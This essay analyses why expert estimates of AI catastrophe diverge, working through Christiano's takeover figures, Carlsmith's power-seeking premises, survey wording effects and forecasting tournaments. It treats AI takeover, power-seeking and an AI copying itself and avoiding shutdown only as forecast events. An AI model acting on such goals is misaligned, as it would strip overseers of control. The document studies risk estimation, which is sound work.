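People who discuss AI risk often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to some terrible outcome, but often don't say which outcome they mean. Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, ran into this problem in 2023 when people misinterpreted numbers he had given on a podcast. Bove (2023) reported in *Fortune* that he was thinking about a "full-blown A.I. takeover scenario". TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* had a 50% chance of doom in its headline, but also quoted him as giving AI takeover a 10–20% chance.

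*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces a list of probabilities that Christiano published to clarify his views. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive wars |
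| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% additional extinction, 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

The same set of beliefs could give him a "p(doom)" of 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on what the question means. The two numbers in the TechRadar article are roughly consistent with the list, since 50% is close to his figure for a ruined future and 10–20% is close to his figures for takeover.

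The second and third rows also show that the number of deaths is a poor measure of the loss of the future. On Christiano's figures, about half of takeovers don't kill most humans within ten years. By "most" he means more than half, so the 20% isn't a probability of extinction. He admitted that he was being somewhat loose himself, because the 9% in the third row depends on the assumption that extinction is about as likely as the deaths of most people.

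Christiano's estimates also depend on assumptions about policy. He would raise his 15% estimate for a takeover by systems that humans build to about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent one, though he warned that "no effort" isn't a clear condition. He also said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, so the difference between 20% and 22% isn't meaningful. The difference between 22% and 46% is more meaningful, because the larger figure includes every takeover plus other ways the future could be ruined.

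One commenter, who put the probability of a ruined future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%. The list removed much of this apparent disagreement, though neither of them had changed their beliefs. Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's six premises but about 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. The superforecasters gave 1% for the six premises but 6% for an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. Some surveys combine extinction and disempowerment in one question.

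Christiano's 46% is about nine times Carlsmith's original 5%, but the two estimates cover different causes and periods. Christiano's 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build is a closer match for Carlsmith's event, though it has no 2070 deadline. Carlsmith's 5% also allows for a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible by 2070. If we assume they will be, his estimate rises to about 8%. If we start instead from his later estimate of over 10%, and keep his 65% chance that the systems will be feasible by then, it rises to more than 15%. The two men may therefore have largely agreed on how dangerous these systems are.

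## How different readings pass through the arithmetic of a model

When people read a model's final event differently, as they did with Christiano's "doom", their totals describe different outcomes and can be far apart. If the ambiguity is in an earlier premise, two experts can give different figures for every premise and still reach the same total, because a reading that lowers one figure may raise the next.

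This example uses a model with two nodes. The first is whether an "advanced system" arrives by some date, and the second is whether AI causes a catastrophe if one arrives. One expert reads the term leniently and counts any system that beats the best humans at a single important task, such as hacking. The other reads it strictly and counts only systems that beat the best humans at most of these tasks, so every system she counts also meets the lenient reading. The figures in this example are invented, and the calculations in this section are this report's own unless credited otherwise.

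| Reading | System arrives | Catastrophe if it arrives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Strict | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

These experts differ by a factor of two on both nodes, but they could have the same beliefs. Both could think there is a 45% chance that only weaker systems arrive, and that weaker systems would never cause a catastrophe. The expert who reads "advanced system" more leniently counts those harmless futures as ones where an advanced system arrives, and so gives a higher probability of arrival and a lower probability of catastrophe given arrival.

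The strict and lenient totals match only if every catastrophe involves a system that meets the strict reading. If weaker systems caused a catastrophe in 2% of the futures where nothing stronger arrived, the lenient total would rise by 0.45 × 0.02 to 0.099, while the strict total would stay at 0.09. Carlsmith adds a percentage point or two to his estimate, partly to cover gaps like this.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* shows a similar trade-off, in which a broader condition is more likely to be met but less likely to lead to disaster. If APS systems are feasible, the six-premise version gives an 80% × 40% = 32% chance that incentives are strong and alignment is difficult. Given both, the last three premises have about a 25% chance of all being true. The three-premise version in the appendix requires only that alignment is difficult, however strong the incentives are. It puts the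 chance of that at 35%, and the chance that disaster then follows at 20%.

The narrower version gives a total of 5.1% and the wider one 4.6%. The wider total shouldn't be lower, because it covers every future that the narrower one does, but Carlsmith rounds both to 5% and considers small differences noise. He also tried to keep his versions consistent with each other, so their agreement isn't independent support for the 5%.

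Comparing experts' overall estimates is therefore safer than comparing their answers to a single premise, as long as the experts agree on the final event and each keeps to one reading throughout.

### Changing readings partway through

An expert who uses the lenient reading for arrival and the strict one for catastrophe gets 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18. If he does the reverse, he gets 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045. The first result is four times the second, although his beliefs are the same in both cases. Using either reading for both terms would give 0.09.

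An expert could easily read "APS system" differently from one of Carlsmith's premises to the next. Carlsmith's definition requires such a system to outperform people only at "some set of tasks", and an expert who has just read that may give the premise about timelines a high probability. By the fifth premise, on the disempowerment of roughly all of humanity, the expert is probably picturing something that can outwit governments. If the expert answers as though every APS system were that capable, the overall estimate will be too high.

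The size of the error depends on how many of the futures that meet the lenient reading also meet the strict one. Call that share *r*. Since P(catastrophe | strict) is P(catastrophe) divided by P(strict), going from lenient to strict gives

P(lenient) × P(catastrophe | strict) = P(catastrophe) ÷ *r*

Going from the strict reading to the lenient one multiplies the correct total by *r* instead. Here *r* is 0.45 ÷ 0.9 = 0.5, so the expert is wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If only a tenth of the futures that meet the lenient reading also met the strict one, he would be wrong by a factor of ten. The factor doesn't depend on how dangerous he thinks AI is.

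Reading a term differently could realistically change the total by a factor of two. The superforecasters' medians were 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI. Someone who agreed with both would halve her total if she used the AGI figure for Carlsmith's first premise and then estimated the danger from APS systems in general.

### Averaging answers to different questions

A modeller with several experts may average their answers to each node and then multiply the averages. For the lenient and strict readers this gives

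0.675 × 0.15 ≈ 0.101

Both experts' totals were 0.09, so the extra 0.011 comes entirely from the method. The relevant identity, which the builders of the software version of Carlsmith's model also use, is

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance

The covariance is negative when people who give high answers to one question tend to give low answers to the other, as they do here. The error is small when the readings differ twofold, but it grows quickly as they move further apart. If the lenient reader had given 0.9 and 0.05, and the strict reader 0.09 and 0.5, both totals would be 0.045. Averaging the answers at each node and then multiplying the averages would give about 0.136, three times as much.

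Differences in belief often have the opposite effect. Suppose a pessimist gives 0.9 and 0.20, an optimist gives 0.45 and 0.10, and both read the terms identically. The node averages are still 0.675 and 0.15, so the modeller again gets 0.101. But the experts' own totals are 0.18 and 0.045, which average 0.1125. A table of average answers to each premise would be the same for this pair as for the lenient and strict readers.

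Carlsmith's reviewers are more like the pessimist and the optimist. Nine of them gave a usable figure for all six premises. Averaging the answers to each premise and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the results gives 11.2%. High answers to one premise therefore tend to go with high answers to the others, which is what differing beliefs would produce. But Kokotajlo and Lifland account for nearly three quarters of the 11.2%, so the pattern depends heavily on their answers.

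A more basic problem with averaging across readings is that the average isn't the probability of the event under either reading. The probability that an advanced system arrives is 0.9 on the lenient reading and 0.45 on the strict one. Their average, 0.675, would be a probability only if people tossed a coin to decide what "advanced" meant. If someone built a superb hacking program and nothing stronger ever arrived, nobody could say whether the event forecast at 0.675 had happened.

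Carlsmith averaged the two sets of answers, and the two totals, from the superforecaster who answered under two definitions of strategic awareness. The six averaged answers multiply to about 0.005%, but the averaged total is 0.1%, twenty times as high. Averaging can't explain the whole gap, because however much the two sets of answers differed, the averages imply that the mean of their products couldn't be more than about 0.03%. So at least one of this forecaster's totals must have been higher than the product of the answers behind it.

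### Ambiguity inherited from earlier premises

Each of Carlsmith's six premises assumes that the earlier ones are true, so an expert has to interpret all six to estimate the probability of the last. If each premise had just two plausible readings, the whole argument would have 2⁶ = 64 versions. An expert estimating the sixth premise could be assuming any of 32 versions of the first five.

The participants in the 2023 workshop ran into this problem with high-impact failures, the fourth premise. Their reading of the third premise left open whether aligned APS systems exist alongside the misaligned ones. To estimate the fourth premise, they had to consider several kinds of future:

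- People have already deployed aligned APS systems and use them for defence.
- Warning shots have led to a strong response without help from such systems.
- A misaligned system appears suddenly and improves too fast for anyone to respond.
- AI advances slowly, but every system is misaligned.

They then had to judge how likely each future was and how likely a trillion dollars of damage was in each. Even a simplified version, which considers only whether aligned systems exist, needs three separate estimates:

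P(failure) = P(aligned exist) × P(failure | aligned exist) + P(none exist) × P(failure | none exist)

where every probability assumes that the first three premises are true. Suppose an expert thinks that high-impact failures have a 40% chance of happening if aligned systems exist and an 80% chance if they don't. If she also thinks that aligned systems are as likely to exist as not, she should answer 60%. Someone who shares these beliefs but takes the third premise to mean that nobody manages to build an aligned system should answer 80%. A third person, who takes it to mean that careful companies succeed and reckless ones don't, should answer 40%.

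Rewording the fourth premise wouldn't bring these three people's answers together, because the ambiguity is in the third premise. They could agree completely on what the fourth premise means, including the dollar amount of damage, and still give different answers.

Someone who takes the third premise to mean that nobody succeeds should also think it half as likely to be true as the expert who answers 60% does. This more than offsets her higher answer to the fourth premise, so the product of her two answers is one third lower than that expert's. It is lower because her reading leaves out the failures that happen when aligned systems do exist. A researcher who compared only the answers of 80% and 40% might conclude that these experts disagree about how companies respond to warnings, and look for evidence about that.

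Carlsmith also warns, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that people may struggle to imagine how their views would change if the earlier premises were true, and so may treat the premises as less closely connected than they are. Imagining this is presumably even harder when an expert isn't sure what she is supposed to assume.

### Fitting a curve to the reviewers' answers

The 2023 software version, which runs in the modelling program Analytica, represents the disagreement among Carlsmith's reviewers. For each premise, it treats their answers as a sample from an underlying distribution and fits a logit-normal curve to them.

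The fit uses log-odds, also called logits. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has about 2.2, 10% has about −2.2, and 0.1% has about −6.9. Log-odds can be any number, so a modeller can describe them with a bell curve. Converting the curve back into probabilities keeps every value between 0 and 1. A quantity has a logit-normal distribution if its log-odds follow a bell curve.

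The builders based the width of each curve on the variance of the reviewers' log-odds and centred the curve on the median answer of whichever reviewers the user selects. The software draws a random value for each of the six premises, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of the totals that experts might give.

The fit uses only the numbers, so a misreading counts the same as an opinion. For the catastrophe premise, nine reviewers gave figures from 50% to 98%, and the standard deviation of their log-odds, a measure of spread, is about 1.5. The anonymous computer scientist, who probably ignored the condition, answered "far below 0.1%". If a modeller enters that as 0.1%, the standard deviation rises to about 3.2. The fitted curve then implies that roughly one expert in six would give the premise less than 19%, although nine of the ten reviewers gave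 it at least 50%.

Thorstad's 0.1% for alignment difficulty has a similar effect, raising the standard deviation for that premise from about 1.1 to about 2.5. His answer seems to rest on a real belief about power-seeking, so a modeller has good reason to include it. But the modeller would have to read the reviews to know that, because both numbers enter the fit in the same way.

The software also draws the value for each premise independently. The builders acknowledge that the answers are probably correlated, but their model doesn't represent this. Suppose half of a large group of experts gave the lenient answers of 0.9 and 0.10, and the other half gave the strict answers of 0.45 and 0.20. If a program independently drew one of the group's answers for each premise, a quarter of its simulated experts would get 0.18 and another quarter 0.045. An expert would get those totals only by changing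 readings partway through, which nobody in the group did. A fitted curve would blur the numbers but create the same kind of mismatched pairs.

Drawing the answer for each term independently breaks up the runs of high answers from Carlsmith reviewers like Kokotajlo. One of the builders' charts shows a 50% chance that an expert would put the total below 1% and a 10% chance of one putting it above 15%. Four of the twelve actual reviewers gave a total below 1%, and three gave one above 15%. Twelve people are too few to prove much, but the difference is in the expected direction.

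### Why more spread lowers the median

The builders also started from Carlsmith's six probabilities and gradually widened the distributions around them. With no spread, the overall estimate was 5%. At the widest setting on their chart, the median had fallen to about 0.75%, while the mean had hardly changed.

Suppose an event needs two steps, each with a probability of 50%, so the total probability is 25%. Now suppose experts are equally likely to rate each step at 10%, 50% or 90%, independently of the other. The nine possible totals are 1%, 5%, 5%, 9%, 9%, 25%, 45%, 45% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is still 25%. Five of the nine totals include a 10% rating, which keeps them at 9% or less, while the three totals above 25% are high enough to leave the mean unchanged.

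The mean in the software version falls very slightly because the builders held each premise's median fixed, not its mean. Widening a logit-normal curve around a fixed median moves its mean towards 50%, which lowers the mean for the four of Carlsmith's six figures that are above 50%.

The mean, or ordinary average, is the relevant figure for someone deciding how to bet. If a fair coin toss decides which of two other coins to flip, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that does so 1% of the time, the chance of heads is the mean, 50%. The builders make the same point about catastrophe and call the apparent fall in risk an illusion. An entrant in the Future Fund's essay contest had similarly added spread to Carlsmith's premises and reported a risk of about 1.6%, using a geometric average of the odds. A commenter pointed out that the ordinary average of the same results was 9.65%.

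The effect on the median reverses when a model lists the steps to safety instead of the steps to disaster. Suppose catastrophe happens unless two problems are both solved, each with a 50% chance. The chance of catastrophe is then 75%, but adding the same spread as before raises its median to 91%. More disagreement can therefore make the median risk look lower or higher, depending on which steps the modeller lists.

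Some of the spread in estimates may come from experts reading the premises differently, and vaguer wording would probably widen it. A modeller who used the median could then make catastrophe look less likely just by asking vaguer questions.

### The superforecasters' 0.2% and 1%

Multiplying the superforecasters' May 2023 medians for the six premises gives

80% × 90% × 58% × 25% × 5% × 40% ≈ 0.2%

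Their median for the overall probability was 1%, about five times as high, a difference Carlsmith noticed when he published the results. Leaving out the last premise gives only about 0.5% for disempowerment. A single person who gave all these answers would be contradicting herself, because the catastrophe she put at 1% requires disempowerment and so can't be more likely than it.

However, a group of perfectly consistent people can produce the same pattern, because the product of a group's median answers can differ from the median of its members' products. In the first-round answers from September 2022, the medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.9%. If we instead multiply each person's own answers first, the median product is about 0.14% for the twenty superforecasters who gave a figure for every premise. The first figure is more than six times the second, although both come from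 almost the same set of answers.

The overall median also went from about a third of the product of the medians in September 2022, when it was 0.3%, to about five times the product by May 2023. If shifting interpretations caused both gaps, they must have lowered the overall median in one round and raised it in the other. Some superforecasters may also have raised their overall estimates deliberately, since Good Judgment had asked them in its survey whether multiplying many premises had distorted the result.

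A few of the individual answers suggest that people changed readings. One superforecaster gave 15% for disempowerment, 10% for catastrophe and 15% for the overall probability. The total in a chain of conditional probabilities can't be higher than any of its factors, so the overall probability should have been at most 10%. Another gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, but that person's six answers multiply to about 0.007%. Both sets of answers would make more sense if the forecasters had stopped assuming the earlier premises and started estimating how likely each event was overall. They might instead have included catastrophes that bypass some of the premises.

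These cases were unusual. Fifteen of the eighteen superforecasters whose first-round answers allow the comparison gave a total within a factor of two of the product of their own estimates. The published spreadsheet gives only group medians for May 2023, so the 1% figure can't be checked the same way.

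## How much of the divergence comes from definitions

A forecaster whose total is higher than one of its own factors may well have changed readings partway through, but a few such cases don't tell us how much of the disagreement among experts comes from readings. To work that out, a researcher has to know both each expert's estimate and the reading behind it. If X is the estimate and R the reading, the spread of the estimates splits into two parts:

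Var(X) = E[Var(X | R)] + Var(E[X | R])

Var is variance, the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, and E is an average. E[Var(X | R)] is the average variance within readings, or how much experts differ when they have the same event in mind. Var(E[X | R]) is the variance between the readings' means. Dividing it by the total variance gives the share of the divergence associated with differences in reading.

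Suppose two experts read a question leniently and answer 80% and 60%, while two others read it strictly and answer 40% and 20%. The lenient mean is 70% and the strict mean is 30%. Each is 20 percentage points from the overall mean of 50%, so the variance between readings is 20² = 400. Within each pair, both answers are 10 points from the pair's mean, so the variance within readings is 10² = 100. The difference in readings therefore accounts for 400 of the total variance of 500, or 80%.

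Nobody can do this calculation for Carlsmith's reviewers, because the published spreadsheet has a column for X but none for R. A few reviewers said in their comments how they understood a term, but most didn't. Lists of people's p(doom) have the same gap. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for arriving at a number.

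A researcher could guess how each expert read the terms, but the guess would often rest on the estimate itself. For example, the main reason to think the anonymous computer scientist misread the catastrophe premise is that their answer was so low. If a researcher assigns an unusual reading to everyone with an unusual answer, readings will seem to explain most of the spread whether or not they do.

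Recording the readings wouldn't be enough either, because people choose their own. Someone who has worried about AI for years may think of a takeover when she sees the words "AI catastrophe", while someone who hasn't may think of a stock-market crash. The variance between readings would then include a difference in belief. In the example above, the two lenient readers may be pessimists who would have given high answers on either reading. The formula can also understate the effect of readings. If pessimists tend to read a question strictly and optimists leniently, the two groups may have the same mean, and the formula will give readings a share of zero even though every expert would change her answer under the other reading.

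### Wording experiments with AI researchers

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning respondents to different versions of a question. AI Impacts, a research group, has done this in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Most of them answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they had a deadline.

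| Cause | Deadline | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% |
| "Future AI advances" | Within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% |

Applying the formula to these figures, with the assigned wording in place of R, gives a variance of about 3 between the three group means and an average variance of about 557 within the groups. The wording therefore accounts for roughly 0.6% of the total variance, and almost all of the disagreement is among people who answered the same question.

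How respondents read the terms may still matter. All three questions contain the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which respondents were free to interpret. One respondent might have counted only extinction, while another also counted a comfortable life under AI rule. Any difference between them falls within the groups, where it looks like a difference in belief. The 0.6% is the effect of adding a deadline or changing the named cause, which are small changes compared with, say, replacing extinction with the loss of a trillion dollars.

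The question about loss of control also drew higher estimates than the question about AI advances, with a mean about three points higher and a median twice as high, even though it seems to describe a narrower event. If humans can't control an advanced AI system and it wipes them out, then AI advances have caused human extinction, so the first event can't be more likely than the second. Chance would rarely produce such a gap between the means in samples of this size, and the 2022 survey had a similar one, with 20.5% for loss of control and 15.7% for AI advances.

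Two wordings can get different answers for three reasons. In a definition effect, the wordings describe different events, so both answers can be right. In a framing effect, they present the same event differently. In incoherence, the answers together break a rule of probability, as these do if one takes the questions literally. Each respondent saw only one version, so no single respondent was incoherent here, but the group averages can't all be correct.

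Framing is a plausible explanation, since naming a specific way for things to go wrong can make disaster easier to imagine. But some respondents may also have read the question as conditional, and estimated how likely extinction is if humans can't control AI systems. That probability is higher than the one the question asked for, and the question's grammar makes the misreading easy. The survey didn't record how respondents interpreted the question, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

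The same people divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, well below the means in the table. One would expect it to be higher, because people had to assume that HLMI will exist, and extinction was only one example of an extremely bad outcome. Having five options may have led people to spread their probability across them. But someone who thinks that disempowerment would be "on balance bad", and no worse, could consistently give a low figure here and a high one in the table. Either the framing of the question or a difference in values could therefore explain the gap.

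Changing a definition sometimes has no visible effect. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, giving a list of examples. For some respondents, they added work on bias in AI models to the list. The two versions got almost identical answers. Perhaps most respondents already counted work on bias as safety research, or answered from a general attitude to AI safety and paid little attention to the list.

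In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people working on long-term AI risk. The 44 respondents each saw two questions. The first asked how likely the future is to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research. The second asked about the same outcome, but caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were about 20% for the first and 30% for the second. The different wordings may explain the gap, because someone who thinks no amount of research would have prevented a disaster can count it under the second question but not the first. Bensinger warned that respondents had added many caveats that the overall figures don't capture.

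### Tasks, occupations and dates

The largest gap due to wording in the AI Impacts surveys is between the forecast dates for two similar milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" requires the same for every occupation. Under both definitions, respondents are meant to consider whether automation is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it. In 2023, the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 (1,714 respondents) and of full automation of labor by 2116 (774 respondents).

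The date for full automation is 69 years later than the date for HLMI, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Yet an occupation seems to consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. The two dates should then be close together, with full automation coming no later than HLMI.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two questions got different answers, but they suggest several possible reasons. Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption only in the HLMI question. The question about full automation came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Considering a surgeon's job in detail may make anyone more cautious.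 Respondents may also have imagined physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. Or they may have estimated when firms would adopt the machines, although they were instructed not to.

Those last two suggestions are differences in reading, and a clearer question might remove them. The effect of thinking about surgeons first is a framing effect. The assumption about science is a real difference between the events, though its effect would have to be very large to account for 69 years by itself. So the survey shows that changing the question can move a forecast by decades, but we can't attribute all of those decades to definitions.

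The survey also tested the effect of framing while keeping each milestone's definition word for word the same. Half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached by fixed years, and the other half gave the years by which its probability would reach fixed levels. The wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years in the group given fixed years and 17 years in the group given fixed probabilities. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also mention a much larger effect among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question came with examples of the odds of other unlikely events.

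Experts probably aren't that easy to sway. AI researchers are used to numbers, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Still, the doubling occurred with no change of definition, so a difference between two surveys may not come from their terms.

People can also misread a question when they report the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a panel of AI experts whose forecasts the institute is tracking for three years. On one question, members had to predict how the other members would answer, but the institute first reported the result as though it were a plain probability. It revised the report after readers pointed this out. Any agreement or disagreement between the original figure and another survey's would have come entirely from the write-up.

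### The tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is better evidence on whether people still disagree when they share a definition. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast events with written definitions, such as an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The organisers rewarded them for sharing persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

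Human extinction is the event that leaves the least room for interpretation. For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, an eightfold difference. Different readings of "extinction" seem unlikely to explain that gap. The two groups could disagree a little about what "caused by AI" covers, since an AI system might help someone build a weapon or start a war. But to explain the gap, the superforecasters would have to exclude most of the ways the experts think AI could kill everyone.

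Changing the event from extinction to catastrophe shifts the estimates almost as much as changing the group of forecasters. The AI experts put catastrophe at 12%, four times their figure for extinction, and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%, between five and six times theirs. If a journalist asked for the probability of "an AI disaster", a typical expert who took that to mean extinction would say 3%, and a typical superforecaster who took it to mean catastrophe would say about 2%. The journalist could then report that the two groups nearly agree, although they are far apart on both events.

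A difference in general forecasting ability doesn't seem to explain the gap either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the participants hadn't engaged with each other properly. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction. He thought even a smart person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions. If so, the participants could share a definition and still fail to understand one another.

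### The adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up in April and May 2023, partly to test this objection. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together eleven people sceptical about AI risk and eleven concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

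All the forecasters used the same definition when they estimated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted as unrecoverable if, starting before 2100, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years.

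Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and other material that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with people who work on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. Moderators attended about 35 of these. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum.

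| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

At the end, the least worried member of the concerned group still gave a higher probability than the most worried sceptic. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics told them.

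The participants seemed to understand what kind of AI was coming. They forecast the arrival of "powerful AI", defined as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The concerned group gave it an 88% chance by 2100 and the sceptics gave it 90%, so the sceptics' 0.12% estimate didn't come from dismissing advanced AI. Some sceptics argued that the remaining tasks might be important and that an AI system would also need strong physical abilities to do great harm, so they may have pictured a somewhat less formidable machine.

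The two groups disagreed about what happens afterwards: how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant area, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world will change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics were also less willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

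The participants and organisers proposed about 250 near-term questions whose answers might narrow the disagreement between the two sides. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, the answer would on average shrink a gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If the groups had merely been using a word differently, they could have closed much more of the gap by explaining what they meant, without any new evidence.

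This is the strongest evidence available that much of the divergence survives clarification, but it has weaknesses. The groups mostly understood each other well, according to follow-up surveys, but perhaps not perfectly. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the concerned group began describing its position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, while the sceptics left this out when they described the same position. A reader of the summary on another site was confused about how the study had operationalised several things, so the project's written definitions weren't always clear to outsiders.

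A more serious weakness is how the organisers chose the participants. They recruited sceptics who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament, where the question was already defined. Anyone whose scepticism disappeared once they knew what the question meant would have given a higher figure there and not been invited. The study therefore shows that careful people can disagree very widely about a well-defined event, but not how common such disagreements are or how much of the spread among ordinary experts they account for.

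The definition also leaves out much of what worries people about AI. If AI systems took permanent control but kept people comfortable, Carlsmith would call it disempowerment and probably an existential catastrophe, but under the study's definition it is neither extinction nor collapse. One concerned participant lowered her forecast partly because she had moved some of her probability from existential catastrophe to "takeover". The 20% and 0.12% are good evidence about extinction and collapse, but weaker evidence about whether people would agree on the final event in Carlsmith's chain.

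The organisers listed as an open question whether their definition of "AI takeover" matched people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. They also asked forecasters when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens, with as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that not every participant would necessarily regard this displacement as bad, so a forecaster could expect it in 2045 and welcome it.

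### Wider outcomes and longer horizons

The two groups' estimates were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability of at least one of several bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction caused by AI, whether through the AI's own intentions, an accident or human misuse; a 50% fall in the population because of misaligned AI; and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

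This question changed both the outcome and the deadline, so it can't show whether a narrow definition of catastrophe had hidden agreement between the groups. Researchers would need to change the outcome and the deadline one at a time to find out which mattered.

Another question in the study comes close to doing that. Both groups estimated the chance, with the same 2100 deadline, that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. This is a looser outcome than existential catastrophe, since billions of people could survive and rebuild. The concerned group gave it 32% and the sceptics 1%. The gap was still very large when only the outcome was loosened, which suggests that most of the agreement over a thousand years came from the longer horizon. The sceptics spread their probability of disaster fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the concerned group put most of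 theirs before 2100. However, the 60% question didn't include low well-being, which might also have contributed to the agreement.

The looser outcome widened the gap in percentage points, from about 20 to 31, but narrowed it as a ratio, from about 167 to 32, and on the log-odds scale used in the software model, from 5.3 to 3.8. The variance formula is just as sensitive to the choice of scale. On a scale of plain probabilities, a definition that moves a sceptic from 0.12% to 1% has almost no effect, although it multiplies the sceptic's estimate by about eight. Anyone who reports the share of divergence that comes from definitions should therefore say which scale they used.

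In conversation, people often leave the deadline out of a question. A sceptic from this study, asked for the "risk from AI", could honestly answer 0.12% if he took it to mean collapse this century, or 30% if he took it to mean serious harm within a thousand years.

### What experts picture when they think of AI

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, attributes more of the disagreement to definitions and background knowledge. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, mostly academics. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and how well they knew certain terms from machine learning and AI safety. The survey didn't ask for a probability of doom.

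The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw future AI as an agent that people may be unable to control. Field concludes that some disagreements arise because experts conceive of AI differently. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with basic safety concepts. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name, though it is the idea behind the power-seeking claims that Thorstad examines.

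If one expert thinks of a chatbot when she reads "AI" and another thinks of an APS system, they are answering different questions. Some of the comments suggest that this happens. One respondent said the biggest misconception is that warnings about catastrophe are only about large language models. Another, who had in mind slow damage to society from things like misinformation and inequality, thought people were wrong to associate catastrophic risk with rogue AI. Field defined "AGI" as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, but several of the nine statements refer to "future AIs" or "catastrophic risks" instead.

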